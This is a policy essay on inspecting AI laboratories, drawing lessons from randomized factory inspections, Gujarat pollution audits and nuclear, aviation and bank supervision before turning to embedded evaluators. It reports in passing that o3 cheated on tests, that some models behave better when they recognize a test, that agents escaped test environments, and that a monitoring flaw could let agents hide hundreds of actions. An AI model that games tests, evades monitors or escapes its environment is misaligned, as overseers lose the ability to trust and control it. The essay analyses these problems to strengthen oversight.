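Stop orders, licensed audits and a spending floor would all depend on inspectors who can change how a company behaves. Nobody has inspected AI laboratories for long enough to show whether they can, so the evidence has to come from other industries. The best evidence comes from factories and other ordinary workplaces, where regulators have sometimes picked sites to inspect at random.

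### Safety inspections chosen by lottery

It is hard to tell what an inspection achieved unless the workplaces to be inspected were chosen at random. Inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong, so the workplaces they visit often have more injuries than those they don't. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector visits, which can make a useless inspection look effective.

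From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, pairing each with one from the same industry and part of the state. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent in the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 2 to 18 percent for injuries and about 8 to 51 percent for costs.

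In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, one of the researchers, told Congress why they counted workers' compensation claims, which inspections give nobody a new reason to record. Employers must also keep a log of injuries, but inspectors often find the log incomplete and tell them to fill it in properly, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled after federal officials fined a few large plants millions of dollars for bad records.

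The researchers also checked whether inspections harmed the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment and payroll didn't fall detectably. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but so uncertain that the true effect could have been anything from a fall of 8 percent to a rise of nearly 9 percent.

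A larger study of federal inspections found a smaller effect at first. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the same three researchers studied 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates that had been in a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces that the lottery picked had 3 percent fewer injuries that kept someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80 percent of the picked workplaces, and for those the reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, the probability of a result at least this large would be 7 percent, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

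These figures probably understate the effect, because within the next three years inspectors also visited 24 percent of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the reduction at 9 percent over five years, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it paid only about $1,400 for each injury avoided on that estimate and $4,250 on the lower one.

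Studies that don't assign inspections by lottery tend to find larger benefits. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled research from Europe and North America and found that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury. Most of that research had no random assignment, so some of the difference may come from workplaces that were inspected after a bad year and would have improved anyway. The reduction of between 4 and 9 percent found when inspections were assigned by lottery is a safer guide.

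Just as a factory inspector can recognize a missing saw guard, an inspector at an AI laboratory such as Larkfield could spot a test computer left connected to the internet, the sort of fault behind several of the summer's break-ins. The California result is decent evidence that inspections reduce familiar mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they reduce dangers no inspector has learned to recognize.

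It would also be harder to tell whether the inspections were working. Suppose five laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and inspections cut that to 0.5 percent. There would then be an average of one catastrophe every 40 years instead of every 20, and decades could pass before anyone noticed the improvement. A regulator could count near misses instead, such as agents escaping their test environments. But if Larkfield reported 20 of these before its first inspection and 40 afterwards, the increase might only mean that it had started keeping proper records. Laboratories have no equivalent of compensation claims to check those records against.

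Levine also warned against judging a voluntary safety program by its members' injury rates. The US government runs one for employers with good safety practices, and its members have far fewer injuries than their industries' average. But employers can't join or stay unless their injury rate is below average. If 100 ordinary firms adopted the program's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have below-average injury rates for a couple of years by luck, and only those firms could join. AI policy could easily make the same mistake with California's voluntary AI audits. If the companies that buy them have fewer incidents, that may only be because careful companies are more likely to buy audits.

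### Auditors who reported what their clients wanted

The Indian state of Gujarat has required private pollution audits since 1996, under a system close to the one Illinois has chosen for AI. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and sent the regulator a report. The safeguards were strong on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, could not work for the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report.

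In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested these auditors' honesty by sending engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon afterwards. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent were. Auditors also reported that 73 percent of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself for these particles, while the engineers found 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the law.

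Many auditors had probably not taken the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. An auditor who already knew what result the client wanted could save the laboratory fees by skipping the tests.

The researchers then worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The change had four parts:

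- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for real measurements.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20 percent of readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

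Auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change. Some cheating continued. Auditors still put 39 percent of plants in the band just under the limit for smoke particles, while engineers found only 14 percent there.

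Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. For a common measure of organic waste, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence on the average reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to keep these plants in, because the plants had long records of violations.

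However, the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 percent of the plants at least once. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Larkfield would be in much the same position under the Illinois law, since an honest audit could cost it at most $1 million for a first violation.

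This is the strongest evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from AI companies, as California's expert panel has suggested. But the experiment tested the four parts together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. A legislature that assigned auditors but never rechecked their work would be adopting a policy the experiment didn't test.

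Rechecking would also be harder in AI. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney within days of each other should get similar numbers, but two competent teams testing whether the same model can help with biological weapons could disagree because one was better at getting answers out of it. A regulator could still ask a second team to repeat the first team's exact procedure on a saved copy of the model. That would catch an auditor who invented results, which was the main problem in Gujarat, but not one who chose a weak test.

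Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The results since then are less encouraging. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined 26 of the audit reports for 2017 to 2019. Only six calculated the plant's total emissions, and five of those got it wrong, according to *Other important issues*, a chapter of the national auditor's 2022 report on air pollution. Some figures didn't match the regulator's own inspections. The regulator hadn't raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public couldn't see any of the reports.

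CAG's findings suggest that nobody was reading the reports very closely. They don't prove that the auditors had gone back to lying, because CAG looked at power stations, refineries and other plants that were mostly much larger than those in the experiment. Between 2008 and 2020 the number of permits the regulator had issued more than tripled, to 73,527. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts. Researchers from leading universities had supervised the auditors during the experiment, and the understaffed agency evidently found it difficult to continue that supervision.

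### Why more visits did little

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat, this time with the government's own inspectors. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, they randomly assigned 481 of 960 polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one visit at the start of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator couldn't choose which plants got the extra visits.

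*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), an early version of the study, reports that inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit these plants and to cite them for violations. But they did not find more plants polluting at five or more times the limit, or impose costly penalties more often. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall significantly. Judged only by visits and citations, the extra inspections would have looked more effective than they were.

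The extra visits mostly went to the wrong plants. When inspectors could choose, they visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be the dirtiest ten times. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) models these choices and estimates that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This estimate comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the experimental results. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal agency that inspects workplaces in the United States could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they were likely to do the most good.

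Random visits worked in California but not in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the Californian study compared workplaces chosen by lottery with similar ones that were not chosen, while many plants in Gujarat were already getting visits. Schubert and colleagues cite evidence that the first visit improves compliance the most. Another likely reason is that extra visits achieve little when most of the violations they uncover bring no serious penalty.

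There are only about five leading AI companies, so a government could inspect all of them. Inspectors would mainly have to choose what to examine inside each one. Suppose Larkfield runs 500 safety tests a year, 10 of them have dangerous faults in their setup, and inspectors have time to examine 25. If they pick at random, they will find one fault every two years on average. Now suppose they know that 50 of the tests gave a model some access to a network, and that 8 of the 10 faults are among those. If they examine 25 of the 50, they will find about four faults a year.

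Officials can use their discretion to harass a company, and engineers who know what inspectors look for can be careless about everything else. Inspectors can also misjudge where the problems are. The 2018 study concluded that Gujarat's regulator had poor information about pollution, even though it chose its targets fairly well. A sensible program would spend most of its visits on suspected problems and the rest on randomly chosen tests, which would show inspectors the problems they had missed.

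### What nuclear, aviation and bank inspectors can rely on

No one has run a comparable experiment on inspections of nuclear plants, aircraft makers or large banks. These industries are more like AI in that a single failure can do enormous damage, and their regulators have tried arrangements that people now propose for AI laboratories. But their inspectors have help that an AI inspector would lack.

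| | Knowledge of what goes wrong | Accident record | Designs | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Mostly settled physics and engineering | Decades of operation, few severe accidents | Change little over decades | More than 90 US reactors |
| Airliners | Settled for structures and engines, less so for software and pilots | Long, with published crash investigations | Stay in production for decades | Thousands of aircraft, often hundreds of one type |
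| Banks | Settled accounting, unpredictable depositors | Centuries of failures | Change with the market, but accounts stay comparable | Thousands of US banks |
| AI laboratories | Largely unsettled | A few years of incidents | A new model every few weeks or months | About five leading companies |

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing its own inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and extended the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A site normally has at least two of these resident inspectors, who work there full-time. They watch the control room, walk through the plant, follow maintenance and read the operator's records of faults.

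The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation on inspections, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a nuclear plant's operator to give inspectors rent-free office space on site. It also gives them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have met the rules on security and radiation. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. To keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they watch, the NRC normally moves them to another site within seven years.

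Operators pay for the inspections but don't choose the inspectors. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, through yearly fees and an hourly charge of roughly $300 for inspections. If Larkfield had two resident inspectors who each worked 2,000 hours a year at that rate, it would owe $1.2 million, or 0.012 percent of its revenue.

Nuclear rules on access, rotation and fees could carry over to AI laboratories with little change, and some proposals to embed evaluators there use them as a model. The standards inspectors check against are harder to transfer. A reactor's license specifies which equipment must be working and how long the operator may run without it. If an emergency pump fails and the operator can't repair it within the stated time, the reactor has to shut down, and nobody has to prove first that an accident is coming.

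AI regulators could copy this for the few things they already understand. A license might require Larkfield to stop its agents if the system monitoring them fails for more than an hour, and to keep them stopped until it works again. Regulators couldn't yet set a limit on how deceptive a model may be, because nobody can reliably measure that.

Resident inspectors' contribution to safety is difficult to measure. American nuclear plants became considerably safer after 1979, but operators also improved their training and control rooms, and the industry created its own body to inspect plants. Every site got resident inspectors, so there are no plants without them for comparison.

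Inspectors who live next to a danger can still miss it, and their agency can still fail to act. In 2001 the NRC suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

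### Letting Boeing check Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new type of airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. The law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, the unit that did this work had about 1,500 people. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to act for the FAA, which had an office of fewer than 50 people to oversee them.

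Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single faulty sensor showed it was too high. During development, Boeing had made the software about four times as powerful as in the original design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel set up by the FAA, reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached separate groups of FAA staff in fragments. The agency therefore didn't understand the system well enough to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

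The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012. The pilot described the result as catastrophic, according to the report. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

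Some inquiries blamed delegation, but an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA could not do without it. That is plausible, since American airlines had an excellent safety record under it. In late 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work.

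Officials would be even more tempted to delegate in AI, because Larkfield's engineers know its newest model far better than any official could. The case of MCAS suggests that officials should themselves inspect whatever is new or has changed substantially since they last looked. That is a small part of a new 737, which mostly resembles earlier ones, but it may be nearly everything that matters in a frontier model, so an AI regulator that followed this advice could delegate much less.

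Aircraft certifiers also have a numerical safety target. FAA guidance accepts a failure that would destroy an aircraft only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Boeing's engineers could misjudge whether a design met that standard, but they and the FAA agreed on what the standard was. When an aircraft crashes, independent investigators publish the cause and the whole industry learns from it. AI has no comparable target, and after the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators depended on OpenAI for much of their access.

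### Problems that bank supervisors saw

A team of examiners supervises each large American bank throughout the year. The team reads the bank's internal reports, meets its managers, and rates its finances and management. When examiners find a weakness, they send the bank a formal finding that it must address, and they mark the most serious findings for immediate attention. This supervision is the closest existing model for the standing inspection team that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.

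Silicon Valley Bank had such supervision, and it failed in March 2023. The bank had tripled in size in about two years and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March.

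The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct seven weeks later, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It found that examiners had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming, but had identified many problems. In November 2021 they sent the bank six findings about its ability to handle large withdrawals. In 2022 they criticized its board, lowered their rating of its management, and began preparing a formal enforcement action. When the bank collapsed, that action was still unfinished and the bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

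Barr concluded that when supervisors found problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The Government Accountability Office, in a separate review released the same day, also found that supervisors had been slow to escalate problems. Barr also blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision since 2018, but that conclusion is more open to dispute because he favored stricter rules.

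The bank's internal models showed that rising interest rates would breach its own risk limits. Instead of reducing the risk, its managers changed the models' assumptions in 2022, which lowered the reported risk. An AI company could similarly hide a dangerous test result by changing how it runs the test. Inspectors should therefore ask to see any change a company makes to a test soon after a model fails it.

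Permanent teams and formal findings would work in AI laboratories much as they do in banks. A law could set the consequences of findings in advance, to avoid the delay at Silicon Valley Bank. If Larkfield left a serious fault in its test environment unrepaired for 30 days, it might owe a daily fine, and after 60 days it could lose the right to start new agent tests. The company could ask a judge for more time, but the official who found the fault wouldn't have to persuade cautious superiors to act. Minor findings would need gentler treatment, or inspectors would hesitate to record them.

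Bank supervisors also keep their findings secret, partly because publishing them could start a bank run. AI laboratories have no depositors, so inspectors could publish most findings once the company had fixed any security holes described in them. Outsiders could then see how long each problem had gone unfixed, which hardly anyone outside the Federal Reserve and the bank could see in 2022.

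## Whether inspectors can see enough inside an AI laboratory

Examiners noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems because banks keep accounts that a trained outsider can read. Every plan to inspect AI laboratories assumes that an outsider with enough access could similarly tell a safe laboratory from a dangerous one. Whether inspectors could do so depends partly on how much the companies show them, but even an inspector with full access would have to rely on tests that can't prove some of the things people most want to know.

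### Testing from outside

Anyone can test a model that is on sale. A researcher with an ordinary account could ask Larkfield's model for help with a pathogen and publish its answers. If it refuses, she can't tell whether the model is unable to help or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone later steals the weights or finds a way around the filter. She also can't test the model before its public release.

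OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. They can warn the company before release, but they often have little time. In 2025 METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought o3 could score higher if testers worked harder to draw out its abilities, and noticed that the model tended to cheat on tests. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Both accounts can be true, because access to the right model doesn't guarantee enough time to test it.

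More weeks of testing wouldn't solve everything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model that staff are running. Apollo does external evaluations and would gain from more demand for them, but the summer's incidents support its argument.

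### Reading documents and testing monitors

Outsiders have learned a good deal from documents that the public can't see. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) was more critical, because it did not think the company's report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from this model automating research. The conclusion may still have been right, but an outsider without the private material would have found it harder to judge, because the public report only summarized Anthropic's internal tests and a survey of how staff used the model.

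Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further in a pilot in February and March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Outsiders have also tested the companies' monitoring systems by attacking them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. An inspector with legal powers could return a month later to check. OpenAI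 received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that couldn't mention what OpenAI had removed.

Access to records is also much less useful if inspectors don't have time to read them. The Hugging Face investigators began with two days at OpenAI and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

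### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Anthropic began working with a team of evaluators from METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic has three levels of evaluator, and METR is the only one at the highest level, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

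OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, and their terms are much narrower. The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with the access allowed under two of the OpenAI agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
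| What they can see | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests of model behavior, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
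| Publishing | No prior approval; Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; nothing on models used only in-house |

Anthropic has largely given the access it promised. METR may also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. The main weakness is the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Suppose Larkfield's 1,000 technical staff each produce three pages of relevant records a day. Six evaluators who each read 100 pages a day would cover a fifth of those records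 and have no time left to test anything.

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged this was less than METR had proposed.

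*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms on conversations, which are especially restrictive. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield tells an evaluator that managers cancelled a test to save time. Under terms like these, the evaluator could publish this only if Larkfield formally confirmed it or the evaluator could establish it independently. If there were no record and Larkfield declined to confirm it, the evaluator could report that Larkfield had declined and explain how this limited the conclusions. A government inspector could interview the managers and put their answers on file.

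OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Some of the terms are good, since Transluce will report what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly essential to the deal. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, thinks the company is quietly abandoning the September promise, but it is too early to be sure.

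As of early December, there is little evidence of what embedded evaluators can find. Transluce is only starting, and Apollo has been working for a few weeks at most. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it is unclear how much the new access contributed to them.

Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious, since an evaluator who sees everything could take trade secrets to a rival. A law could deal with this better than a contract. It is already a crime for federal employees to disclose, without authorization, trade secrets they learn through their work, and Congress could extend the same rule to private evaluators. It could then require companies to show evaluators more.

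### What a test can prove

A tester needs only one success to prove that Larkfield's model can write a working attack on a server, but even 300 failures in a row wouldn't prove that it can't. They would show with 95 percent confidence only that the model succeeds in less than about 1 percent of such attempts. At a 1 percent success rate, a million similar attempts by customers would still produce 10,000 working attacks.

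That calculation also assumes that customers try the same things as the tester. Someone with a cleverer prompt, better software or another month might succeed where all 300 attempts failed. METR said that more effort would probably raise o3's scores. A test result is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. A regulator could allow for this by requiring safeguards well before a model reaches the dangerous score, though nobody knows how large the margin should be. Models that recognize a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use, which makes any reassuring result less reliable.

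Inspectors could also look at ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need to sample what a model does when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Inspectors might learn from Larkfield's logs that its agents have never tried to copy themselves and still not know what next month's agents will do.

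Laboratories also release models too often for a yearly audit to keep up. If Larkfield releases a model every six weeks, it releases eight or nine a year, and an auditor who spends two months on one will probably finish after the next has gone on sale. At that pace, Apollo's four months would span about three releases.

Larkfield's procedures change more slowly than its models. If the company runs the same checks before every release, an auditor can examine how it handled the last nine and form a fair idea of how it will handle the tenth. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois is much better suited to judging these procedures than to judging any single model. Evaluators would still have to be there all year to test new models as they appear.

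### Inspections that could cause accidents

To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers often switch off its safeguards and give it tools. Larkfield's model might then get into a hospital's computers during a test meant to protect the hospital. Several of the summer's break-ins happened during evaluations, some run by outsiders, including the UK government's institute. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity testing after its models reached real systems and had resumed it with new controls by 31 August, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

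Inspectors should disconnect the test computers from the internet unless the test requires a connection, and someone with the power to stop the test should watch it run. An inspection law should also say who pays if an inspector's test harms a third party, because otherwise the company will blame the inspector and the inspector will blame the company's equipment.

Keeping evaluators' questions secret from a laboratory can make testing less safe. If the European Commission makes Larkfield stop logging what the Commission's evaluators do, Larkfield's staff might not notice that a test had escaped onto their network. The evaluators would have to keep their own logs and watch them constantly.

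Attackers can also steal from inspectors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and another in which attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An organization holding the secrets of five laboratories would be a more attractive target than any one of them. In the summer, OpenAI required evaluators to use its devices and leave them on site, which was inconvenient but is a sensible precaution to copy.

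### Too little money and too few people

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too small to assess models reliably. Anthropic spent that much on research computing about every 11 hours in the first half of 2026, based on an estimate by Tom's Hardware. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

An inspector can spend less than a developer and still do its job, just as a tax office can audit a much richer company. But $15 million would pay for only small teams. If CAISI placed six people in each of five laboratories, at $400,000 a year for each person's salary and costs, it would spend $12 million and have $3 million left for computing, security and headquarters staff. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, which would pay for larger teams and proper test equipment.

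Money won't immediately produce qualified inspectors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because auditors can't judge work that none of them understands. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also call for experts in privacy, mental health and physical safety, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports. The guidelines would have auditors examine the company's internal incentives too. All of this would be useful, but covering it would take far more than six people. A government that starts small should probably begin with security and test procedures, where a few specialists can find serious faults quickly.

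### A compulsory test with a deadline

CAISI's size would matter even more under OpenAI's June blueprint, which proposes a compulsory federal test that can't block a release and lapses at a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes in a critique of the blueprint that the test would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

If CAISI had three teams and each needed six weeks to test a model, it could test 26 models a year. Five companies that each released a model every six weeks would release about 43 a year. Roughly 17 of those, or two in five, would go on sale without a finished test, and the companies would have broken no rule. CAISI would need five teams to test them all.

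The institute also objects that many of the tests don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI has begun to improve itself. OpenAI's plan leaves CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it will be measuring. The plan also doesn't define "severe risk", though several of its duties depend on the term. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

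The plan would override state laws. If Congress overrode them in 2027 and CAISI's methods weren't ready until 2029, developers would go two years without the Illinois audit or an adequate replacement. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving each state rule in force until the federal test that replaces it is working. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five leading laboratories, the government might be able to do the assessments itself faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

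OpenAI's deadline might be fairer if CAISI could extend it once, for a stated reason, when a model is clearly more capable than any CAISI has tested before.

### Staying on good terms

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organization accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it the model access it needs, free of charge. In October, a METR employee told California senators about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, a conflict of interest that unpaid work doesn't remove. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

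METR's record suggests that the pressure hasn't stopped it from criticizing AI companies. It complained publicly about o3 and later found Anthropic's reasoning inadequate, and both companies have since given it more access. But outsiders can't see the criticisms an evaluator withholds, and a less famous organization might not dare to criticize companies as often.

Embedding evaluators could make this worse. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators who become friends with Larkfield's engineers over a year may hesitate to write a report that costs those friends a bonus. Nuclear regulators try to limit this by moving resident inspectors between plants. AI inspectors could also rotate among the five leading laboratories, but with each move they would have another company's secrets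 to protect.

An assessor can have even closer business ties to the laboratory. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the inner workings of models, and the main audience for its work will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. He thinks the assessment arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

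People also move between the companies and the organizations that write about them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 authors on how to carry out California's law, notes that one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. Another author went to the California agency that receives the companies' risk summaries. These are policy researchers, not evaluators, and such moves can spread knowledge as well as encourage favoritism. Still, someone who may soon apply for a job at Larkfield has a reason to be gentle with it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company's program includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

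More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to let several groups in at once, with the same access as the companies' own safety staff and full control over what they publish. A group that left out a serious fault would then risk another reporting it. Paying evaluators from a common fund, which Anthropic has endorsed, would also help. But a company that can withdraw access has leverage over every evaluator it admits, whoever pays them, and a legal right of entry would remove that leverage.

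### What an inspector could establish today

With that right and a competent team, an inspector could already answer many questions about Larkfield. Security specialists could try to break into the server that holds the model weights and check whether test computers have a route to the internet. The inspector could find out how many people work on safety, whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release, and whether managers have overruled her. The records should show whether Larkfield ran the biological test it promised, who saw the result and what they decided. An auditor could also check how the company uses its compute, to within a few percentage points if the more hopeful estimates are right.

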